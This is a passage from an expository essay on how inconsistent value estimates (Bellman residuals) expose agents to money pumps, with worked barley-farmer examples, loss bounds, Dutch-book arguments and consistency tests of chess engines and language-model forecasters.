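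The farmer with the cart had a residual of 2 at home, because she valued her barley at 10 there and at 13 at the crossroads. A trader can buy it from her at home for 10, pay 1 to drive it to the crossroads, and sell it back to her there for 13, for a profit of 2. She then pays 1 to drive it home. She has the same barley and is 4 poorer, whereas each round trip without the trader cost her only 2.

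When the estimates are all wrong by the same amount, the trader's profit comes from interest. If the true values are zero, the agent with γ = 0.99 whose estimates were all 100 too high will buy a worthless position from a trader for 100 and sell it back for 100 one step later. In the meantime, the trader lends out the 100 and earns about 1.01 in interest. Discounted to the time of the first trade, that interest is worth 1, which equals the size of the residual.

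Brutsche, Schmidt and Sester (2026), in *Arbitrage in Estimate Nothing*, found such a trade in a method for pricing financial contracts that Dümbgen and Rogers proposed in 2014. The method values a contract under several market models and averages the results, giving more weight to the models that have predicted market prices better so far.

In their example, a share costs 2 today, and interest rates are zero. The contract pays the square of the share's return over the second of two periods. S is the share price after the first period.

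| | Today | After the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Value under model 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value under model 2 | 4 | 2 + S |
| Weight on model 1 | ½ | S/(1 + S) |
| Weight on model 2 | ½ | 1/(1 + S) |
| Price of the contract | 5/2 | 2 |

A higher share price makes the contract more valuable under model 2, but it is also evidence for model 1, and the two effects cancel exactly. The contract's price therefore falls from 5/2 to 2 whatever happens to the share price. A trader can sell the contract short today, buy it back one period later, and keep ½. He doesn't need to own the share or know which model is right.

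Each model is consistent on its own. Brutsche and colleagues trace the problem to the models' weights. The method updates these weights using the probabilities of actual market movements, but applies them to valuations that use a different set of probabilities, under which the share's expected return is zero. Prices would be consistent if the method averaged the pricing probabilities once, at the start, and then updated that fixed mixture.

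They also point out that the profit exists only if someone will trade at these prices. If the numbers are just valuations, the certain fall from 5/2 to 2 is still an inconsistency, but nobody loses money. Similarly, a trader has nothing to buy from or sell to an agent that uses its table of value estimates only to choose actions, and never to set prices.

### When the next state is uncertain

In these examples, the trader knew in advance how much the agent would value the position one step later. The hopeful farmer's barley is a harder case, because next season she will value it at 20 if the price is high and at 10 if it is low.

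Suppose the trader buys her harvest for 10.7, pays 1 to store it, and sells it back to her next season. With γ = 0.9, her two possible valuations next season are worth 18 and 9 in today's money, so he gains 6.3 if the price is high and loses 2.7 if it is low. These two results are her temporal-difference errors. Their average is her residual of 1.8, so he profits on average but can still lose money.

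To remove the risk, he also sells her a claim that will pay next season whatever value she then puts on the stored barley. By her probabilities, this claim is worth 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 10) = 13.5 today.

| The trader's cash, in today's money | Price is high | Price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the harvest | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Stores it | −1 | −1 |
| Sells the claim | +13.5 | +13.5 |
| Sells the barley back | +18 | +9 |
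| Pays out on the claim | −18 | −9 |
| Total | +1.8 | +1.8 |

At either price, the farmer ends up with the stored barley, having paid 2.8 for storage that she could have had for 1. This is a sure loss, although she would have chosen the best action in every state and would never have wanted to abandon her plan. Her estimate of 10.7 for the harvest was also correct. She loses because she trades both at that price and at prices based on her wrong estimate for a bad market.

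The trade also requires the agent to be willing to buy and sell claims on the next state at prices that match its own probabilities. If the agent trades only positions, a residual at a state with random transitions gives the trader a profit on average, but this trade no longer guarantees one.

Brutsche and colleagues use the same kind of trade in an appendix. A share costs 100 and can rise by 10%, stay the same or fall by 10% in each of two periods. An option gives its holder the right to buy the share for 100 at the end. The pricing method values the option at 553/128, or about 4.32, but a claim on the option's next price at 2245/512, or about 4.38. The trader buys the option, sells the claim, and closes both at equal prices one period later, keeping 33/512, or about 0.06. The weights on the two models don't drift up or down on average in this example, so checking the weights alone would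 not reveal the problem.

The farmer might try to protect herself by raising her estimate for the harvest to 12.5. This makes the residual at Harvest zero, but she still overvalues the barley by 4 if the price is low. If that happens, the trader can sell her another load for 10, which will save her only 6 on feed. If the price is high, he does nothing. At harvest, then, she faces what the philosopher David Lewis called "a risk of loss uncompensated by any chance of gain", but not yet a sure loss.

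The trader can make the loss certain with a side bet. At harvest he offers to pay her 2 next season if the price is low, provided she pays him 2 if it is high. She thinks this is fair. If the price is low, she wins 2 on the bet and loses 4 on the extra barley. If it is high, she loses 2 on the bet. Either way she loses 2, which is worth 1.8 today.

### Christensen's three bets

Philosophers know this construction from a debate about changing beliefs. Under the *reflection principle*, the probability a person gives a claim H today, on the supposition that she will give H a probability of k tomorrow, should also be k.

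Zollman and Dorst use a version closer to the Bellman equation, in which today's probability has to equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to give an event a probability of 0.6 or 0.2 tomorrow should give it 0.4 today. A ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs is worth the probability of the event, and it brings in nothing until it pays out. For this ticket, the requirement is the Bellman equation without rewards, discounting or choices.

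In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, which Rabinowicz reports, an agent violates the principle. Let E be the event that tomorrow she gives H a probability of ½. Today she thinks that E has a probability of 1/5 and that, if E occurs, the probability of H is ¾. She may be afraid of becoming too sceptical about H. A bookmaker offers her these bets:

1. Today, a bet on E that costs 1 and pays 5.
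2. Today, a bet on H that costs 15 and pays 20, with a full refund if E doesn't occur.
3. Tomorrow, if E occurs, he offers her 10 in return for a promise to pay him 20 if H is true.

Each bet is fair by her probabilities when she takes it. Taking the third bet amounts to selling back the bet on H for 10 after buying it for 15.

| | E occurs, H true | E occurs, H false | E doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|---|
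| Bet on E | +4 | +4 | −1 |
| Bet on H | +5 | −15 | 0 |
| Tomorrow's bet | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If E occurs, the value she puts on a ticket paying 20 falls from 15 to 10. This loss of 5 has a probability of 1/5, so it costs her 1 on average. The bet on E spreads that cost evenly over all the cases, and the trader's side bet on the price of barley had the same effect. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) gives the scheme with general prices and names Goldstein, van Fraassen and Gaifman as authors of such arguments in the 1980s.

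Rabinowicz shows that an agent with foresight can't escape by refusing today's bets if the bookmaker is as persistent as the dean. Suppose he will make tomorrow's offer whether or not she bets today, and adds a small reward to each of the three bets, worth less than 1 in total. Today she thinks that tomorrow's bet, if E occurs, will lose her nearly 5, but she knows she will accept it then. If she refused today's bets, she would still accept tomorrow's and would only forgo the rewards for today's, so she takes all three. A resolute agent would take today's bets and turn down tomorrow's.

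The bookmaker has to make his last offer exactly when E occurs, so he must know what her probability for H has become. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the scheme fails at this step. If E occurs but the bookmaker doesn't notice, he never makes the last offer, and she wins 4 + 5 = 9 if H is true. Her loss is sure only if he can't be wrong about her state of mind, and Rescorla sees no reason to ignore the cases where he is wrong.

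This is a good objection when the agent is a person whose beliefs are hidden, but it is weaker when the agent posts its prices, because the trader can read them.

But posting prices can also help the agent. In an example from Zollman and Dorst, an agent gives heads a probability of ½ before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she will become certain of it, but if it lands tails, her probability will stay at ½. Before the toss, the bookmaker buys a ticket from her for $0.50 that pays $1 on heads. If her price is still $0.50 after the toss, he sells her two more such tickets at that price. He makes $0.50 either way, because he collects $1 on his ticket after heads and keeps the $1 she paid for two worthless tickets after tails.

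She posts a price of $0.50 after the toss only if the coin landed tails, so she could stop him by inferring tails from her own price and lowering it to zero. Zollman and Dorst conclude that, as long as she reliably acts on her probabilities, her inconsistency either disappears as soon as she starts to act on it or leaves her open to exploitation. An agent with a fixed table of estimates never makes such an inference from its own prices.

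The trader must know both the current price and how it will change, though. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) proves that any single sequence of forecasts and outcomes fits some probability model in which every forecast was correct, given what was known at the time. Someone who watches an agent's estimate fall from 10 to 6 can't tell from this alone whether the agent was inconsistent or had bad luck. By the time he has seen the whole sequence, it is too late to bet. The trader in these examples avoids the problem because he has the agent's full table and knows the transition probabilities.

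### Why consistent estimates are safe

Conversely, if the residual is zero at every state, no finite series of trades at the agent's estimates can guarantee it a loss.

To prove this, split every trade into holdings that last one step. Someone who buys a position and keeps it for three steps might as well sell it and buy it back at the same price after each step. In today's money, holding one position during step t brings in

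γᵗ [ rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) ].

Suppose whoever holds the position takes the best action according to the agent's estimates. Then the average of the bracket under the agent's probabilities is the residual at sₜ, which is zero. The trader can choose how many positions to buy or sell based on everything that has happened so far, but not on the next state, which he doesn't know yet. His expected profit on the step is therefore also zero. If he holds the position and takes another action, his expected profit can't be higher. Side bets at the agent's probabilities also have an expected profit of zero.

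The trader's total expected profit from a finite number of such trades can't be positive. A guaranteed profit would make it positive, so the trades can't guarantee him one.

The proof assumes that every position either is sold back at the agent's estimate or reaches an end where the estimate equals the actual payment. Without this assumption, an agent can have a residual of zero at every step and still lose money. Suppose it values a worthless position at 6 forever, in a game with no rewards, no discounting and no end. Anyone can sell the agent that position for 6 and walk away. Similarly, the player of the number game who used a table made for the opposite goal passed all 1,000 checks between neighbouring steps, but a trader could still exploit the mismatch between the last 100 entries and the real scores.

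The series must be finite because fair bets can otherwise add up to a profit that is almost certain. A gambler who bets 1 on a fair coin, and doubles his stake after each loss, is 1 ahead as soon as he wins once. With unlimited credit and unlimited time, he wins eventually with probability one. The usual definition excludes such schemes. According to *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2016), probabilities are coherent if, whatever finite set of bets someone accepts at the matching prices, at least one outcome leaves her without a loss. (Outcomes in which the bookmaker calls off every bet don't count.)

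*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a sure loss inconsistency can cause for programs that make forecasts and update them on new data. It compares a program's current forecast with the average of the forecasts the program predicts it will make after an update. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities these two forecasts give to any event. If there is a limit on how much the program can owe, a trader can force a sure loss of at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the program's initial wealth. This maximum is one fifth when D is 0.25, and zero exactly when the two forecasts agree. Reason and colleagues note that the result concerns whether a program's valuations are consistent with each other, so neither forecast has to be inaccurate.

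The proof for value estimates has a natural description in probability theory. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets is an example. Jia and Zhou (2022), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, show that the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is equivalent to a martingale condition. In problems with a finite number of steps and no discounting, the value of the current state plus the rewards already collected has to be a martingale. With discounting, the quantity becomes

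Mₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV̂(sₜ).

This is what someone who bought the position at the start has received so far, plus what the agent would now pay for it, all discounted to the start. Its expected change from one step to the next is γᵗ times the residual at sₜ. So if the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, holding the position is a fair game at the agent's prices.

For the farmer with correct estimates, M starts at 10.7. If she stores the barley, M becomes −1 + 18 = 17 at the high price or −1 + 5.4 = 4.4 at the low price, which average 10.7. For the hopeful farmer, M becomes 17 or 8, which average 12.5. The rise of 1.8 from 10.7 is the trader's profit.

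### When the trader can't choose the actions

A position includes the right to choose the actions, and a trader may not be able to acquire that right. For example, he might buy the income from a business while the owner goes on running it. Whether the martingale property holds then depends on who chooses the actions.

*Martingale approach to control for general jump processes* (2019) tracks the lowest total cost that a cost-minimizing controller can still expect, given everything done so far. This quantity never falls on average under any policy, and it stays level under an optimal one. The direction reverses for an agent collecting rewards. If the agent's estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, M stays level on average under the best policy and can fall under any other.

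Selling the agent something it overvalues still works, because whatever the agent chooses to do with it brings in no more than the best action would. If the market price is low and the hopeful farmer pays 10 for another load of barley, she can sell it for 4 or feed it to her animals and save 6, so she loses at least 4.

Buying something the agent undervalues is riskier for the trader. The gloomy farmer valued her barley at 2 when the price was low. A trader who buys it and feeds it to his own animals saves 6, for a profit of 4. He could instead pay her 2 to keep the barley and give him whatever it brings in. His profit is still 4 if she feeds it to her animals and pays him the 6 she saves, but it is 2 if she sells it. If she lets it rot, he loses the 2 he paid, and she has little reason to prevent this because the proceeds would go to him.

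What counts for this trader is the action a that the agent will actually take. His expected profit is

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) − V̂(s).

This equals the residual if the agent takes the action that is best by its own estimates. For any other action, it is at most the residual and may be negative. An agent that sometimes acts at random, or follows a policy that doesn't match its estimates, may therefore undervalue a position without giving an outside investor any way to profit.

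An agent with consistent estimates can also lose money when a trader controls what her contracts pay. Suppose a farmer's estimates are all correct, and she values a load of barley at 6 when the price is low because she would feed it to her animals. A trader with one load of barley sells her ten contracts, each of which pays whatever that load brings in. If she prices them at 6 each, she pays 60. The trader then sells the barley for 4 and pays her 40, giving up 2 on his own barley to take 20 from her. Her estimate of 6 was right for barley she controls, but the contracts depend on the trader's choice. If her state included who makes that choice, she would value each contract at 4, and the trader would gain nothing.

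## How large is the loss, and what limits it?

An agent with inconsistent estimates can do badly even if nobody tries to exploit it, but that loss is limited. A trader may be able to keep taking the agent's money until it has none left.

### Bad choices without a trader

Suppose no residual is larger than δ in size, and the agent always takes the action that looks best by its own estimates. Call this policy π. If someone holds a position for one step while the agent follows π, the average gain is γᵗ times the residual at that state. Adding up all the steps cancels every estimate except the first. If the estimates are bounded, this leaves

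V(s₀, π) = V̂(s₀) + average of [ residual(s₀) + γ residual(s₁) + γ² residual(s₂) + … ].

No residual is below −δ, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the policy earns at least V̂(s₀) − δ/(1 − γ). An optimal policy may take other actions, but each of these brings at most the residual. It therefore earns at most V̂(s₀) + δ/(1 − γ), and the agent's shortfall is at most

2δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 2. It can be tightened to 2γδ/(1 − γ), or 1.8, because both policies start from s₀. The agent's first action contributes exactly the residual at s₀, and the optimal action contributes at most that, so the first step can't add to the shortfall.

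A loss of 1.8 is possible. Suppose a farmer with a discount factor of 0.9 is choosing between two tenants for a field, on a lease that starts next year and lasts forever. One will pay 0.8 a year and the other 1, so their tenancies will be worth 8 and 10 when the lease begins. She values both at 9, which gives residuals of 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.1 and 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = 0.1. Since the tenants look equally good to her, she may pick the one who pays less, whose tenancy is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 today, instead of the other, whose tenancy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

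In *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, Petrik and Zilberstein (2011) credit the limit of 2δ/(1 − γ) to Williams and Baird's *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994), which grew out of a 1993 report. Lee and Yang prove a version with the extra factor of γ for estimates of the values of state-action pairs.

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), Singh and Yee proved a bound that uses the errors in the estimates instead of the residuals. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This is because a bad action can look as good as the best one only if it is worse by at most 2γε, and at worst the agent makes such a mistake at every step. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*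 (2026) extends this bound to agents that use a risk-adjusted value instead of an average over next states.

An agent that doesn't know the true values can't calculate ε. Singh and Yee therefore suggested replacing ε with its upper limit, δ/(1 − γ). As *Upper bounds on policy loss* shows, this limits the loss to 2γδ/(1 − γ)². In the example, that is 18, ten times the limit derived directly from the residuals. Singh and Yee referred readers to Williams and Baird for tighter results.

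Even the tighter limit is often far above the actual loss. The hopeful barley farmer has a largest residual of 4, so with γ = 0.9 the formula 2δ/(1 − γ) allows a loss of 80, but she makes every choice correctly and loses nothing. Petrik and Zilberstein call such limits "often overly conservative" because they ignore where the agent starts. Petrik and Zilberstein also note that the limit halves if no residual is positive, since the optimal policy then can't earn more than V̂(s₀).

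Her problem also lasts only two steps, whereas the formula allows for errors that continue forever. *CC-AOS* (2026) studies problems with a fixed number of steps in which the agent decides only when to stop. It bounds the loss by twice the sum, over the remaining steps, of the largest residual at each step. If twenty steps remain and the largest residual at each is 0.1, the loss is at most 4.

The loss also depends on which states have the residuals. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) bound a policy's loss by the average residual of its own values, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the measured states match those an optimal policy would visit. If the measurements miss some of those states, the factor is infinite. On randomly generated problems, they compared searching for policies with small residuals to searching for policies that earn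 more. Searching for small residuals worked well only when the measured states were a good match.

### How a trader makes the loss larger

A trader who buys or sells one position at a time can expect to gain at most δ on each step. In today's money, even an endless series of such trades is worth at most δ/(1 − γ), or 1 in the example. The agent's estimates don't limit how many positions he can trade at once. If the agent will trade any number at its posted prices, he can trade a thousand at a time and make up to a thousand times as much.

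Treating the trader's offers as extra actions in the agent's problem would extend the limit of 2δ/(1 − γ) to them, but this wouldn't help much because the trader could in effect choose the residual δ. An offer involving a thousand positions can make δ a thousand times larger.

Without discounting, the trader doesn't need large trades. The agent that valued A at 10 and B at 6 paid 3.9 each time it went back to B, so it would lose 3,900 in a thousand rounds. The losses stop only when the agent runs out of money and credit, or its behaviour changes.

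### Looking further ahead

Suppose the agent is in B and looks two steps ahead instead of one. It knows that the trader will repeat his offer, and it can compare three plans.

| Plan | Calculation | What it seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Swap now, then drift back to B | −3.9 + 6 | 2.1 |
| Wait, then swap | −3.9 + 10 | 6.1 |
| Wait twice | 6 | 6 |

The agent waits, intending to swap at the next step. At that step, the three plans have the same values as before, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so it never swaps or pays.

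The trader could exploit this agent if the drift were slower. Suppose the agent would stay in A for two steps before returning to B, and would value A at 10 throughout. Swapping now would also seem to be worth 6.1, because the value falls just after the last step the agent considers. If the trader cuts today's price to 3.8, swapping now seems to be worth 6.2, and the agent pays. In general, an agent that looks h steps ahead misses the fall if the drift takes h steps or more after the swap.

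Even with the original drift, a trader who knows how far the agent looks ahead can redesign his offer and charge 3.9 for a ticket that lets the agent move to A for free at the next step only. Buying and using the ticket seems worth −3.9 + 10 = 6.1, while refusing is worth 6, so the agent buys. One step later, the agent sees that it would drift back after using the ticket, so using it seems worth only 6. The trader offers to extend the ticket by one step for another 3.9, which again seems worth 6.1. The agent pays 3.9 at every step and never moves.

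Looking further ahead works better when the agent discounts the future. According to *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent that looks h steps ahead chooses as if it looked one step ahead using the estimates it would get by applying the right side of the Bellman equation h − 1 times. Each application multiplies the largest possible residual by γ, so the limit on the agent's loss without a trader becomes 2γʰδ/(1 − γ). In the example, looking ten steps ahead lowers this limit from 1.8 to about 0.7. The ticket worked because the error in V̂(A) counts in full without discounting, however far away it is.

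Searching this far can take a lot of computation, because the number of plans usually grows exponentially with h. With four operations and ten turns, the number game has more than a million possible sequences. The agent also needs to predict correctly what its actions will do. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) allows for an imperfect model of the environment in its analysis, and finds that looking several steps ahead makes an agent more robust to certain errors in its estimates.

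### Learning from the losses

The agent could also learn that A is worth less than it thought. Suppose it looks only one step ahead, but each trip through A closes a fraction α of the gap between V̂(A) and V̂(B), while V̂(B) stays at 6. The gap starts at 4, so the trader can charge almost 4 for the first trip, almost 4(1 − α) for the next, and so on. Over any number of trips, he collects at most

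4 + 4(1 − α) + 4(1 − α)² + … = 4/α.

If α = 0.1, he can never get more than 40, of which he could collect about 26 in the first ten trips. If α = ½, the limit is 8. He also has to keep lowering his price. If α = 0.1 and he keeps asking for 3.9, the agent refuses the second swap because the gap has fallen to 3.6.

V̂(B) presumably hardly changes, even if the agent updates it too. A swap at nearly the full gap seems to leave the agent with only slightly more than 6, so the agent has little reason to raise its estimate for B.

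The limit of 4/α covers only one mistaken estimate. If learning about A doesn't improve the agent's other estimates, the trader can exploit those next. An agent whose estimates never change has α = 0, so learning sets no limit on its losses.

### A margin between buying and selling prices

So far the agent has bought and sold each position at the same price. Suppose instead that it buys for m less than its estimate and sells for m more. A trader who buys a position and sells it back one step later then loses m on the first trade and γm on the second. The same is true if he sells first and buys back later. His profit is at most

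δ − (1 + γ)m.

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.053 is enough to make this trade unprofitable. But if the residual is 0.1 at each of the next two steps, the trader can earn 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 by holding the position for both, while the margin costs him only 0.053 × (1 + 0.81), or about 0.096.

To be safe however long he waits, the agent needs a margin of δ/(1 − γ), which is 1 in the example. This is also the largest error that residuals of 0.1 allow in any estimate. With this margin, the agent never buys a position for more than its true value or sells one for less, but it misses some good trades. For example, if it correctly values a position at 10, it will ask for 11 and refuse an offer of 10.5.

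A smaller margin can still help an agent that learns. In the example with A and B, a margin of 0.5 means the agent will pay at most the gap minus 1 for a swap. If α = 0.1, the trader can charge almost 3 for the first swap, and after 14 swaps the gap is too small for him to charge anything. He collects about 17 in total instead of up to 40.

### Keeping to a plan or refusing to trade

The gym-goer had something to gain by keeping her resolution to exercise, but the case for keeping to a plan is weaker when the plan rests on a mistake. The farmer with the cart could sell her barley for 10 at home, but she set out because she overvalued the crossroads. If she had resolved to sell there whatever happened, she would have got 8 − 1 = 7. If she turns back, lowers her estimate of the crossroads and sells at home, she gets 10 − 2 = 8. Commitment would keep her from driving back and forth forever,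 but she does better by changing her mind once.

A spending limit is a more useful commitment. If the agent in B resolves never to spend more than 5 on swaps, it can't lose more than 5 to this trader, however wrong its estimates are. It doesn't need to know which estimate is wrong, but it may have to turn down good swaps after reaching the limit.

The agent could instead refuse to pay to return to any state it has left. This would stop the pump but also rule out the profitable swaps in the version where A brings a reward of 4.

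Refusing all trades completely protects the agent from traders, but it also means missing every good trade. It doesn't improve the agent's other choices, so the farmer choosing between tenants could still lose 1.8.

The hopeful barley farmer could protect herself by adding up a series of trades before agreeing to any of them. She would see that she was going to pay 2.8 for storage that costs 1. This works only if she knows what the trader will offer later.

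### Do competitive markets protect inconsistent choosers?

The trader who bought the hopeful farmer's harvest for 10.7 made a profit of 1.8. If a rival knew the same facts, he could offer her 11 and still make 1.5. Further bids would push the price to 12.5, where the profit disappears. She would then end up with the stored barley at a net cost of 1, the cost of storage.

Laibson makes the same point with apples. Someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save her life might value one at $10 million, but the mistake costs her nothing because apples sell at the same price to everyone. If she believes that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, he can charge her far more. Competition therefore protects an agent only if several traders can offer what it overvalues.

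Laibson and Yariv's theorem that competition rules out money pumps assumes that consumers predict prices correctly and that their preferences are additively separable over time.

Laibson and Yariv also constructed a counterexample for preferences that aren't additive in this way. On day 1 the consumer cares only about c₃, her consumption on day 3. On day 2 she maximises ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α = ½, all prices are 1, and she consumes nothing on day 1. If she reaches day 2 with 0.8, she will consume 0.6 then and leave 0.2 for day 3. With only 0.5, she will save all of it. On day 1 she therefore prefers to throw away 0.3 of the 0.8. Laibson and Yariv found equilibrium prices at which a consumer with such preferences ends up with goods worth less than those she started with.

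In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Larry Selden and Xiao Wei give another condition that rules out a pump in a competitive market. A consumer is *effectively consistent* if naive and sophisticated planning lead her to consume the same amounts at any prices and income, and some unchanging utility function would lead to those amounts too.

Laibson's consumer with logarithmic benefits, who gives later days half the weight of the present, has this property. Suppose she has 6 units to divide over three days at equal prices. She consumes 3 on the first day and, if she is naive, plans to consume 1.5 on each of the other two. On the second day she changes her plan and consumes 2, leaving 1 for the third. A sophisticated consumer also consumes 3, 2 and 1, as would someone with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ on the three days. An observer who saw only her consumption therefore couldn't tell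 that she had changed her plan.

But Laibson's lone trader took goods from this same consumer every day. She accepted his first offer because she judged it by that day's preferences, with weights of 1, ½ and ½. Someone with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would have refused it. Selden and Wei accept that effectively consistent consumers remain vulnerable to carefully chosen trades. Effective consistency describes how she divides her money at market prices, but a trader who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers doesn't have to let her do that.

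The protection that markets give against money pumps has other limits. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences are dynamically inconsistent, there may be no prices at which markets clear and consumers both choose optimally and foresee the future correctly. A theorem about competitive equilibrium doesn't apply to an economy without such prices. In a 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv concluded that when trading is costly, pumps are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour.

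Even without a money pump, consumers can lose money through their mistakes in a competitive market. Laibson describes a printer that cost $29.99 and needed about $2,400 of ink over four years of regular use. In one survey, only 3% of buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought their printer. Competition can push the price of such a printer below what it costs to make, so firms don't necessarily profit overall. But buyers who overlook the price of ink then subsidise those who avoid paying it.

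A rival firm gains little by explaining this pricing to customers, because customers who understand it do better to buy the subsidised product and avoid the expensive extras. Laibson calls this the "curse of education". An agent that relies on learning to limit its losses therefore can't expect sellers to correct its estimates, even when they compete.

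## Have trained evaluators been found inconsistent, and has anyone exploited them?

The agents so far were invented, but researchers have also tested real evaluators, which are programs that have learned to judge a game position or estimate the probability of an event. A test may show that a program's estimates conflict with each other, that an opponent can win a game by exploiting a mistake in them, or that a trader can leave the program poorer through a series of offers. These are separate findings, because an inconsistent program may never meet anyone who can profit from its errors, and an opponent can beat a program whose estimates are almost perfectly consistent.

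### One chess game, two evaluations

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Leela searches through possible continuations and rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), assuming best play by both sides. People can't easily tell whether a rating is right, because Leela plays better than they do, but they can check whether two ratings agree when the rules of chess require them to.

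One check uses positions with a single legal move. As in the number game, only the final result counts and chance plays no part, so a position is worth as much to the player to move as the best position they can reach with that move. If only one move is legal, the value must therefore be the same before and after it. Any difference between Leela's ratings of the two positions, both taken from the same player's side, is a Bellman residual.

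Another check compares Leela's ratings before and after its recommended move. If that move leads to the position Leela would rate highest, the difference is again the residual. But Leela chooses the move before it searches the new position afresh, and may then give that position a low rating. Fluri and colleagues conclude that when the two ratings differ widely, at least one must be wrong. This is certain only if the move is forced. Otherwise, both ratings could be right and the recommended move a mistake, if a better move would have kept the original value.

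The remaining two checks test whether Leela gives equivalent positions the same value, not whether its values are consistent from one move to the next. One swaps the two players' positions, and the other rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
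| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, occurring in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one of them, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

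Using eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising positions, to look for rotated boards that Leela rated inconsistently. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. The low failure rates in the table are therefore less reassuring if an opponent can look for positions that the program rates inconsistently. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, was also consistent in most positions but failed every type of check at least occasionally.

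These results concern single positions and the programs as they were in 2023. Nobody in the study tried to exploit Leela's errors by playing against it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that evaluate chess positions, changing the board in ways that either preserve the position's value or alter it predictably.

### Forecasts that a trader could bet against

Inconsistency in forecasts is easy to measure in money. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat a language model's probabilities as prices and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee. In their hypothetical market, each price adjusts as the trader buys, which limits his profit. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the guaranteed profit is about one cent in a market with a one-dollar subsidy.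 They count any guaranteed profit at least that large as a violation.

The most relevant of their ten checks concerns what the forecaster expects to think later. Write F(P) for the forecast of event P, and F(P | Q) for the forecast of P on the supposition that Q occurs. The check requires

F(P) = F(P | Q) F(Q) + F(P | not Q) (1 − F(Q)).

Suppose a model assigns a party a 70% chance of winning an election if unemployment falls and a 30% chance otherwise, and assigns a 25% chance to unemployment falling. Its overall probability of the party winning should be 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. This is the same simple case of the Bellman equation that applied to tickets on uncertain events.

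However, the model makes all these forecasts at the same time. It could pass the check today and still respond to the actual unemployment figures differently from how its conditional forecasts implied. The check is therefore slightly weaker than the reflection principle, which concerns the probabilities a person will have tomorrow.

Paleka and colleagues took some questions from forecasting websites and generated others from news articles. The table gives violation rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

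| Check | What it requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | An event is no more likely than anything it implies | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) equals the forecast that both occur | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | Today's forecast equals the average of the conditional ones | 47% | 45% |

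Among the models tested, those with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the consistency check. For the conditional check, the correlation between the trader's profit and the size of forecasting errors was 0.92 on website questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the expected-evidence check, it was 0.20 and −0.11, so passing this check is weak evidence of accuracy, as is having a small Bellman residual.

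Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing GPT-4o-mini's inconsistencies would improve its forecasts. Their program asked it several related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to bet against them. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, though they gained least on the expected-evidence check. They did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass some checks without being accurate, since one who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

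Fluri and colleagues had run into the same problem when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Training on real outcomes may work better. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chandak and colleagues trained a model on how forecast events had turned out. The model's consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell, even though the training didn't target them.

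### How much the question matters

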